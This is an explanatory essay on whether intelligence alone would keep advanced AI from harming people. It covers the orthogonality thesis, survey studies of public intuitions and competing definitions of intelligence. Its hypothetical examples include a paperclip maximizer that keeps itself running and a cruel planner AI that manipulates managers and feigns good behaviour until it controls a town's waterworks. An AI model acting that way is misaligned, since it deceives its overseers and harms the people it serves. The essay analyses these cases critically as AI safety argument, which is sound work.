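# Would intelligence alone keep advanced AI from harming humans?

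## The question and the three claims inside it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people need intelligence, and several companies are trying to build versions that outdo humans at nearly every such task. Whether an AI of that kind would harm people is a central question of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing damage. A common answer is that an AI clever enough to outwit everyone on Earth would also see that hurting people is wrong, or at least pointless, and so would show restraint on its own. Restraint here means not doing a harm that one is able to do and could gain from, so a system too weak to hurt anyone does not count as showing restraint.

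People who give this answer may have any of three claims in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most direct claim is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not harm humans. Arguments about it concern either whether recognizing that an act is wrong would give an AI any motive to avoid it, or whether an AI would lose more than it gained by harming people. The behavior of existing AI systems is also evidence, but weaker, because the claim is about systems more capable than any that researchers can test today.

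Another claim is that sufficiently intelligent agents would not build something that could destroy them. These agents might be humans, or they might be AI systems deciding whether to make a more capable successor. People rely on this claim when they argue that the AI companies would surely stop if the technology were so dangerous. The evidence is mostly historical and strategic, and concerns what people have done with other dangerous technologies and what rivals do when each fears that the other will get there first. Intelligent people have also made reasonable arguments for building something that could destroy its makers. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive sooner or later if it was feasible at all, and that it could help humanity survive other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced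 nanotechnology. He therefore concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it, with great care, as soon as possible.

The third claim is that making an agent more intelligent makes it more restrained. One could test this by checking whether people who score higher on cognitive tests do less harm, and whether more capable AI models behave better than less capable ones when their training is otherwise alike.

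Some of these claims could be true and others false. Restraint might rise with intelligence but never far enough to make a very powerful AI safe. Or it might rise only far above the human range, in which case studies of people would miss the effect. And anyone who infers that AI must be safe because companies keep building it is assuming that the claim about builders is true of the actual builders, who have human levels of intelligence.

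### Goals, alignment and how developers make a model

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a final goal. Bostrom's example of an arbitrary final goal is making as many paperclips as possible. An AI with only this final goal would have instrumental goals such as getting metal and factories, and staying switched on, since it can't make paperclips when it is off. In Bostrom's story, it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, which requires no ill will toward people.

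The AI in that story is a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects. "Intelligence" has rival definitions, some of which include good judgement. Bostrom, for example, listed "general wisdom" among the areas in which a superintelligence would outperform people.

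Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity want. Makers and humanity may want different things, and one risk Bostrom lists is a superintelligence that serves only its makers.

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. These are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a developer has the network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including sermons and fraudulent letters. The developer then trains the model on examples of the conduct the developer wants, such as helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. The developer also trains it by reward,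 which means scoring the model's answers and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect people's judgements of which answer is better. In constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging, using a written list of principles. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result and reward success directly.

### Who has held that intelligence brings goodness

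*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) traces the belief to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. If so, every wrong act is a mistake, and a mind that made no mistakes would do no wrong. The paper also cites a modern version by Waser, who argued in 2008 that AI systems would converge on certain moral systems under only mild constraints, because an agent that wants to be logically consistent has to respect other agents' basic rights.

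Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, believed in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, his autobiographical post from 2008, recounts that he already felt this way and wanted a proof that building one was the right thing to do. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect which action is best. People may therefore act as though life has a meaning, even without knowing what it is. He thought that finding out was probably too hard for humans, but that a superintelligence could do it for them. To anyone who objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case the objection has no force.

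The reply leaves out a third case, in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky had unknowingly ruled this out by treating "should" as inherently compelling, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He assumed that a logic able to compel every possible mind was the same thing people mean by "right". The whole argument depends on that assumption, which he never stated in 1997. He knew the standard objection that no one can derive an "ought" from pure logic, but he set it aside because he thought the same reasoning would imply that real things can come only from other real things, and so would prove that nothing exists.

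Another post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Could Anything Be Right?*, describes a related belief, that even a perfectly empty mind would see a moral imperative to think about morality. But the post explains that thinking means running some particular computation, so an AI needs a procedure it trusts and a way of reading the result, and an empty mind has neither. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from the same autumn, recalls his faith that the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, would be "too smart to be corrupted". By 2016, the propositions he asked the economist Bryan Caplan to accept or deny included the statement that AIs are "not automatically nice". Caplan (2016) agreed with that part but found much of the list too full of jargon to judge.

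*What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, a column by the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh in Arab News on 1 October 2026, asks whether the highest levels of intelligence might favour cooperation and kindness over domination. Rafizadeh thinks people imagine a domineering superintelligence because humans evolved amid scarcity and tribal conflict, and points out that a machine need not inherit the drives this history produced. That is fair, but a machine need not inherit human kindness either, which came from the same history. His other support is his opinion that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest, and he admits that his definition of intelligence is unusual. If that definition includes kindness, the conclusion follows from the definition alone and has no bearing on the systems companies are building.

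Rafizadeh accepts that catastrophe is possible and that nobody has yet observed intelligence on that scale. The column also mentions a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI so that it values human well-being. Developers would have little need to do this if intelligence produced those instincts on its own.

Bostrom had distinguished skill at ethical reasoning from motivation in 2003. To the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence, Bostrom wrote, a superintelligence could do it better than people can. People could even ask it how they would judge some outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. But its original motivations would be up to its designers, so a machine could give excellent answers about ethics while its own goal was to make paperclips. Nor should anyone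 expect it to correct that goal by itself, because an agent has a reason to keep its goal if it expects that changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Bostrom limits this point to agents with a clearly identified top goal, and doubts that it applies to humans, whose drives compete.

Bostrom advised designers to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal, but developers using current methods don't write a final goal into the model. They train it by rewarding behavior, then have to infer its goals, if it has any, largely from how it behaves. The model's motives still depend on what developers do, but may not be the ones they intended.

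### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Simon Myers and Jim Everett studied how widely ordinary people share the old belief. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in the United Kingdom and preregistered all nine, filing their plans publicly before collecting the data. They wanted to know whether people's intuitions resist the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

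The studies used three designs. In some, one group read about a highly intelligent AI and another about an unintelligent one. In others, each participant rated an AI, read that a breakthrough had sharply raised its intelligence, and rated it again. In the last study, participants said directly how much such a breakthrough would change the AI. Five of the studies also asked some participants about a human, Tom, who had high or low intelligence or took a pill that raised it. Most ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

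The table gives the results for the AI. The number d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Study by Myers and Everett | What participants read | Morality of the smarter AI | Danger of the smarter AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts forecast high or low AI intelligence | Higher, d = 0.48 | Higher, d = 0.70 |
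| Pilot B | An AI succeeds or fails at designing a vaccine | Higher, d = 0.63 | Slightly lower, d = 0.22 |
| Pilot C | A chatbot-like AI becomes superintelligent | Higher, d = 0.22 | Higher, d = 0.80 |
| Pilot D | An autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | Higher, d = 0.38 | Higher, d = 0.68 |
| Study 1a | Experts rate an AI's intelligence very high or very low | Higher, d = 0.76 | No difference |
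| Study 1b | An unintelligent AI becomes highly intelligent | Higher | Not lower |
| Study 2a | An AI is very good or very bad at reaching its goals | Higher moral motivation | No reliable difference |
| Study 2b | An AI becomes far better at reaching its goals | Higher moral motivation, d = 1.07 | Slightly lower, d = 0.17 |
| Study 3 | As in 2b, with direct questions about change | Higher moral motivation, d = 0.92 | Higher, d = 0.46 |

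In the last three studies, which are the most informative, Myers and Everett told participants to understand intelligence only as instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. They distinguished moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgements) from moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, willingness to help and fairness). A smarter agent might well have more competence, and participants did expect the larger change there (d = 1.25 for the AI in Study 3). But they also expected more motivation, though nothing in the description mentioned it. In Study 2b, the effect on motivation was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom (d = 0.56 for Tom). One would have expected the reverse, since humans depend on cooperation and so have more reason to think it smart to behave morally.

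Some of this may be an artefact. An AI that can barely do anything may strike people as having no motives at all, so part of the rise in "moral motivation" could come from more capable AIs seeming more likely to have a mind. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the vaccine in Pilot B is a good deed as well as a feat of intelligence. Participants may also assume that developers who can make an AI brilliant will take care to make it decent, although that would not explain why they drew the same inference about Tom. According to the data deposit, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, the answers date from 2023, when people had much less experience of capable AI.

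In Study 1a, participants still rated the highly intelligent AI less moral than the average person, at −0.76 on a scale from −3 to 3. So they believed something like the trend, that more intelligence brings more morality, but not that a brilliant machine would be safe. In four of the nine studies, participants rated the smarter AI both more moral and more dangerous. In Pilot A, for example, forecasts of high intelligence raised the average morality rating from 2.57 to 3.20 and the average danger rating from 4.05 to 5.08. Trust in the AI also rose with its intelligence in every study except Pilot C, where it fell slightly.

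Myers and Everett suggest that greater ability makes an AI seem more threatening, but the good motives people credit it with make it seem less so. Consistent with this, participants in Study 3 who expected a larger gain in moral motivation expected less danger, while expected gains in moral competence made no reliable difference.

None of this shows whether the inference is correct. It may be roughly right for current models, because more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the training and testing that developers deliberately add, and say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. If they are right, people who credit intelligence are mistaken about the cause, and may see less need to fund the safety work that produces the good behaviour.

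## Definitions of intelligence and the answer each one gives

Whether intelligence would keep an AI from harming people depends partly on what "intelligence" means. Some definitions allow a highly intelligent agent to want anything, while others count harmful conduct as a failure of intelligence. Someone who switches between these kinds of definition partway through an argument can seem to prove that intelligent machines are safe without having learned anything about them.

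### The g factor

Psychologists have measured intelligence with standardized tests since 1905. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as continuing a pattern of shapes. Charles Spearman called this tendency the g factor, for "general intelligence". The computer scientists Legg and Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that g is a statistical pattern and that psychologists estimate a person's g from scores on many different tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

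Legg and Hutter also quote a statement by 52 experts, who describe intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The description doesn't cover what a person plans for. Two people who give the same answers on a test get the same score, even if one studies out of curiosity and the other to become a better swindler. Researchers might still find that people with higher scores do less harm, but that would be a discovery about people and would not follow from the meaning of g. IQ also only compares a person with other people, so it would mean little for a machine that outperformed everyone.

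### Reaching goals

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would work for machines too. After comparing many existing definitions, they settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They note that it leaves open what the goals are. They then turned it into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

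- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, done and earned so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a job. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
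- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed, idealized computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Σ means "add these up", and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

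The weights reflect Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, which Legg and Hutter consider part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that reason for the weights. K also can't be computed in general, so anyone using the formula has to approximate it.

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game with K = 3 and an insulin pump with K = 5. Real ones would need far longer programs, but the arithmetic would be the same. The game has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and the pump has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32. At the pump, the agent sees a patient's blood sugar and chooses each dose. It earns more the closer it keeps the level to 5 millimoles per litre, which is healthy. An adaptable agent that can expect 0.8 from the game and 0.6 from the pump has a universal intelligence of

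(1/8 × 0.8) + (1/32 × 0.6) = 0.1 + 0.01875 = 0.11875.

A specialist that runs the pump perfectly but scores only 0.2 in the game gets 0.025 + 0.03125 = 0.05625, less than half as much. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue would score very low for the same reason.

Changing the pump's target from 5 to 1, a level that can kill, alters only one digit of the program, so K is still 5 and the weight is still 1/32. If the adaptable agent is as good at reaching the new level as the old one, it again earns 0.6 and its total is again 0.11875, even though it is now poisoning the patient. An agent that worked out that the pump rewarded a lethal level and refused to produce it would earn nothing there. Its total would be 0.1, the same as that of an agent not intelligent enough to operate the pump. E already contains both pumps, because a computer could simulate either one, so refusing to poison people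 lowers an agent's score.

Changing the weights could make skill at harm hardly count, but it could never make it count against an agent, because every weight and every reward is positive. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, point out that K depends on the reference machine, and that someone could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. In the same way, someone could reduce the weight of harmful environments by choosing a machine on which they need very long programs.

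Alexander and Hutter propose allowing negative rewards, or punishments, so that rewards run from −1 to 1. An agent that keeps collecting punishments can then have negative intelligence. The score depends on the agent's rewards, not on whether its conduct is good or bad. In their scheme, every environment has a mirror image in which all the rewards change sign, and every agent has a "dual", which behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. They prove that if each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, the dual's score is the negative of the agent's score. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be zero.

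Suppose a doctor steers every patient to a healthy blood sugar, regardless of what the insulin pump rewards. The doctor scores, say, 0.6 when the pump rewards health and -0.6 when the rewards are reversed, for a total of zero. A poisoner who ignores the rewards also scores zero, as does a machine that always presses the same button.

Alexander and Hutter also consider dropping the minus sign from negative scores. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test must know the answers, and an agent that reliably collects punishments may want them. They accept both versions as valid, saying that the signed score measures performance and the unsigned score measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

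A brilliant doctor scores zero, odd as that seems, because Legg and Hutter's framework makes the goal part of the environment, as a reward that comes from outside the agent. They concede that a separate goal system that rewarded the agent based on the state of the world would be more accurate. A high score therefore shows how much an agent can achieve when rewarded, but little about what it would pursue if left to itself, which is what people worried about superintelligence most want to know.

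The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines intelligence in terms of the agent's own goals. In his 2019 definition, quoted by Müller and Cannon (2021) in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, something is intelligent to the extent that "what it does is likely to achieve what it ...", given the information it had. The word "likely" excludes luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger hands you $10 every time you answer "yes", then shoots you when you say it in the thirteenth round. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what you knew. Russell's definition handles the doctor and the poisoner better than the formula does, because both are intelligent if they are good at getting what they want, but it includes no assessment of whether what they want is good.

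### Learning and breadth

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all, since a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may play superbly and be unable to learn anything else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

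value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over some chosen range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution has to depart from the simplest one that worked in training. Priors are how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant new information it received while learning. Other things being equal, a system that reaches the same skill from a quarter of the information is four times as intelligent.

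Ethics could enter this formula through the "value" given to each task. Whoever does the measuring sets these values, and could give skill at poisoning a value of zero. But Chollet requires the values to be zero or positive, so skill at poisoning could never lower a system's score. Chollet suggests that one might also reward systems for learning safely, but he has in mind danger to the learner. He assumes that the system is trying to do well at its tasks and does not explain why it would.

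*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a newer test in the same tradition from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, puts test-takers in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the objective. It lists "goal-setting", described as identifying desirable future states without instructions, as one of four components of intelligence. In practice, though, the test-taker has to work out how to win a game that someone else has designed. That is hard and useful to measure, but a player could excel at it whether winning meant rescuing the other figures on the screen or crushing them.

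Other researchers have put breadth first. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They start from the psychologists' hierarchy of abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, they left out six physical or sensory domains and derived ten for machines from the rest. Each is worth 10% of the total:

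- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

By this measure OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both getting nothing for storing long-term memories.

Several of the narrower skills on the list sound almost moral. On-the-spot reasoning includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, and general knowledge includes cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what they feel. Good nurses and good con artists both need these skills, and the list doesn't include caring about what others think or feel. One of the memory skills is following a user's rules and corrections over time, whatever those rules are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026),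 which compares definitions of AGI, notes that this definition excludes autonomous agency, so a system could score 100% without pursuing any goals of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues treat dangerous abilities separately. For example, they define "Pandemic AI" as AI that can create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and say that such systems might arrive before or after AGI.

### Adaptive intelligence

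The psychologist Robert Sternberg has moved in the opposite direction. In a 2003 interview quoted by Legg and Hutter, he defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life within your society and culture. This definition restricts goals no more than Russell's does. But in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), Sternberg returned to the old idea that intelligence is adaptation to the environment, and questioned whether general intelligence (g) captures it. In a post about his 2021 book, *Adaptive Intelligence*, he writes that people need to create new systems that will preserve humanity instead of letting it destroy itself. On this view, conduct that ruins one's own world counts against one's intelligence, however ingenious it is.

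Part of the motive for redefining intelligence is disappointment with IQ. In *Time Bomb*, a lecture abstract, Sternberg says that IQs rose by 30 points during the twentieth century but have been "worse than useless" against problems such as climate change and nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about the effects of higher IQ, because nobody knows how the century would have gone with lower scores.

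Intelligence defined as adaptation would do little on its own to restrain a machine. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Humans who poison the air ruin their own environment because they have to breathe it, but an AI does not breathe, so it could destroy the atmosphere and still be well adapted to what was left.

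Tests of adaptive intelligence therefore need a stronger condition. *COVID-19 Has Taught Us What Intelligence Really Is*, a Multiple Intelligences Oasis blog post, describes a test in which people write their own solutions to problems. Examiners score the solutions on how far they seek a common good, balance everyone's interests in the short and long term, and rely on positive ethical values such as treating others as you would like them to treat you. *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment* (Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues, 2022) suggests how to score adaptive intelligence against a fixed standard, whereas an IQ compares people with each other. Once the standard includes the common good, adaptive intelligence is the only definition here that constrains goals.

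### Instrumental and general intelligence

This disagreement over goals gives rise to two terms that recur in arguments about AI risk. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. Russell's definition describes it directly, Legg and Hutter's formula measures it across a huge range of assigned goals, and Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system acquires the skills it needs. General intelligence is the full range of human cognitive abilities, including reasoning about ethics and about one's own goals. Despite the name, it differs from g, a statistical pattern in test scores. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues covers much of general intelligence but includes no test of whether a system can examine its own goals.

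Müller and Cannon use the distinction to attack the standard argument that AI endangers humanity, which they say relies on both meanings at once. The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that there are two kinds of intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that any aspect of intelligence can serve some goal, and so treats all of it as instrumental. Ethical reasoning is a plausible example, because knowing what people consider right would help an AI gain their trust, whether or not it agreed with them.

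The distinction is still useful, because an agent could be good at finding means and never examine its ends. But the definition of general intelligence does not constrain goals either. It includes the *ability* to reason about ethics, and people often understand a moral argument and then ignore it. Perhaps a mind that understood ethics deeply enough would have to care, but that claim needs support from argument or evidence, since the definition does not settle it.

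### A brilliant planner with a cruel aim

A hypothetical AI has the final goal of making the people of a certain town suffer as much as possible. Within days it learns how to run a waterworks. It works out which managers are lonely and which are ambitious, and behaves impeccably until they give it control of the treatment plant, by which time it has also prepared for an investigation into the harm it plans to cause.

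By Russell's definition, this planner is superbly intelligent. It would do well on an IQ test, and it would also do well by Chollet's measure because it learned a difficult job from very little. An evaluator could give it no credit for learning to poison people, but would presumably still give it credit for learning to run a waterworks. The planner could also score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which includes reading people and planning among its skills.

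The planner would score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure for as long as high scores served its plan. Its cruel goal is its own, and an agent that ignored outside rewards would score zero in Alexander and Hutter's version of the measure. But a good planner would respond to those rewards, because doing well at the tasks people set is how it gets into the waterworks.

An AI with a wicked plan could also have general intelligence, provided it could reason about ethics as well as anyone and explain clearly why the plan was wicked. Socrates would have denied that such a mind could exist, but that is a claim about how minds work and doesn't follow from the definition.

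Only the definition of adaptive intelligence excludes the planner, and only when the scoring includes the common good. If the definition required only that an agent avoid ruining its own world, the planner would easily qualify, because it doesn't need drinking water.

### Putting goodness into the definition

If everyone used "intelligent" in Sternberg's sense, which includes the common good, "an intelligent AI will not set out to harm people" would be true by definition, just as "a bachelor has no wife" is. People would then have to call the planner unintelligent, but the town would be in just as much danger from it. They would soon need another word for the ability that let it outwit them.

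If intelligence includes seeking the common good, the open question is whether the systems companies are building do so. The usual evidence of a model's intelligence, such as exam results and working software, shows that it can find effective means to a goal, but not that it seeks the common good. Someone who concludes from this evidence that a model is intelligent, and therefore safe, has used "intelligent" in two senses. Replacing the word with its definition helps avoid this mistake. "An AI that solves hard problems and seeks the common good will not set out to harm people" is hard to dispute, but applying it to a particular system requires finding out whether that system seeks the common good. Building systems that do, and checking that they do, is a large part of alignment.

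Still, broad definitions are more defensible than this suggests. They date back at least to Alfred Binet, who devised the 1905 test and described the fundamental faculty in intelligence as "judgement, otherwise called good sense". In everyday speech, people call a foolish plan stupid even when it is carried out well. Russell's usage has no better claim to be correct, and Chollet says that many definitions may be valid and that the aim is to have a useful one.

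Some of what Sternberg calls unintelligent is also a failure of instrumental intelligence. Most people who help to damage the climate want their grandchildren to live well, so they are working against their own goals. Short puzzle tests are poor at detecting such mistakes, so a definition that draws attention to them is useful.

Definitions also influence what people build. Chollet calls goal definitions and benchmarks "among the most potent drivers of scientific progress", and warns that optimizing for one metric leads to shortcuts in everything it doesn't measure. If so, AI companies that compete on measures of competence alone will tend to neglect what those measures leave out. This is probably the best reason to include something like Sternberg's standard in the tests companies care about.

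Competence and concern for others are better reported separately than merged into one score. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could get 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it could form no lasting memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities. A single score that included goodness would have the same problem. If competence and concern for others each made up half of the total, a cruel but highly competent planner with 100 for the first and 0 for the second would average 50, the same as a kindly, mediocre assistant with 50 for each. Separate scores would still give companies a reason to improve both, and would show which of the two systems should not be given control of a water supply.

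| Definition | What makes an agent more intelligent | Does it constrain goals? | Can the cruel planner be highly intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| g factor | Doing well across many kinds of mental test | No | Yes |
| Universal intelligence | Earning more reward across all computable environments | No | Yes, if it pursues rewards as a means |
| Russell's definition | Acting in ways likely to achieve what it wants | No | Yes |
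| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning new skills from less information | No, though evaluators can give harmful skills no credit | Yes |
| Ten-ability definition of AGI | Matching a well-educated adult in more areas | No | Yes |
| General intelligence | Having more of the full range of human cognitive abilities, including ethical reasoning | Not by definition | Yes, unless understanding ethics would change its goal |
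| Adaptive intelligence | Solving problems in ways that serve the common good | Yes | No |

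## Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

The cruel planner fits most definitions of intelligence, but that doesn't show such a mind could exist. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom was referring to instrumental intelligence.

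Bostrom says "more or less" twice because there are exceptions for both intelligence and goals. Simple minds may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or the processing power to let it guide their decisions. Some goals are also hard to combine with high intelligence, since an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take "more or less" to mean that the thesis describes what is typically possible and allows exceptions.

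The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, the AI in Bostrom's story. Miller and colleagues ask you to imagine that it is about to turn your body into paperclips, but first lets you argue against it. If it were killing you because of a mistake in its arithmetic, you could point out the mistake, but it has made none. The only argument that would matter to it is that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips. Telling it that its goal is pointless would not change its mind, though many people feel that anything so clever would notice this.

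### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that for nearly any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.

A bolder claim is that an agent with any given goal need be no harder to build than other agents of the same intelligence. Yudkowsky calls this the strong form of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum. On this view, the only difficulty in designing a paperclip maximizer would be working out how to make paperclips. The agent wouldn't have to be twisted, inefficient, or unable to notice that paperclips are dull. This claim about designing minds doesn't imply that every training method produces every goal equally easily.

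The strongest claim is that people are likely to build superintelligent AIs whose goals are unrelated to human welfare. Whether this is true depends on what developers want and what their methods produce, so knowing which kinds of minds are possible isn't enough to settle it.

Different safety arguments need different claims. The possibility of even one bad superintelligence is enough to refute the view that a sufficiently intelligent AI is *guaranteed* to be good. Yudkowsky also wants to show that if developers make a mistake with an AI's goals, the AI won't decide to be nice instead. For that to be a practical worry, AIs with bad goals must be about as easy to make, and as capable, as AIs with good ones. If they were all weaker in some way, developers might notice the weakness, and better-behaved rivals would outperform them. An argument that AI will *probably* be catastrophic needs the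 claim about likelihood, along with evidence for it.

People can easily defend the modest claim and then argue as if they had established the boldest one. The name "orthogonality thesis" adds to the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis more carefully, as saying that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. It concludes that if most goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing an AI, that it won't. Even this conclusion requires slightly more than showing that a power-seeking AI is possible, since many possible things are too unlikely to worry about.

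### Why Bostrom thinks the thesis doesn't depend on Hume

Bostrom begins by arguing that human minds are very similar to each other. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains with nearly identical structures, and their minds, though they seem very different, were similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and it could plan for that goal as effectively as for any other.

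One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would form certain moral beliefs, which would change what it wanted. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might steer the world towards some outcome despite being so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

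Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Likewise, a machine might fall short of full rationality and still be extremely powerful.

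This makes the thesis easier to defend, but also narrower. It leaves open whether a generally intelligent mind, which can reason about ethics and question its own goals, could keep whatever goal it started with.

Yudkowsky argues more directly that such agents are no harder to build. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for one that produced more. They would remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it helped. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses tiny titanium cubes instead. A person who had to sell cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop because cubes are boring. If the same calculations directly controlled another mind's actions, with no family or payment involved, that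 mind would make cubes for their own sake and be just as good at it.

The argument is weakest at its last step, which assumes that the calculations would work as well outside a mind whose other interests help it notice what matters.

### From an idealized agent to one that people could build

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asks which goals a very capable algorithm could have, setting aside the dispute about moral philosophy. His argument has three steps.

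Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, an idealized agent described by Marcus Hutter that is, in theory, the best possible agent at collecting reward. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can turn the measurement into a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue whatever signal it gets. AIXI is impossible to compute, so Armstrong then imagines giving an agent with similar powers the task of designing an AI that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G. If the designer succeeds, an intelligent agent with goal G is physically possible. Anyone who denies that such an agent can exist has to say that the designer must fail, and that a human society that badly wanted to build one would also fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.

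Both of these steps have gaps. Yudkowsky notes that a computable relative of AIXI can have goals only about what reaches its senses, such as the reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world. Such an agent would make paperclips only as long as that was the best way to get its reward signal. Also, the best physically possible agent with goal G might still be mediocre. Armstrong's thought experiment makes this seem implausible but doesn't rule it out.

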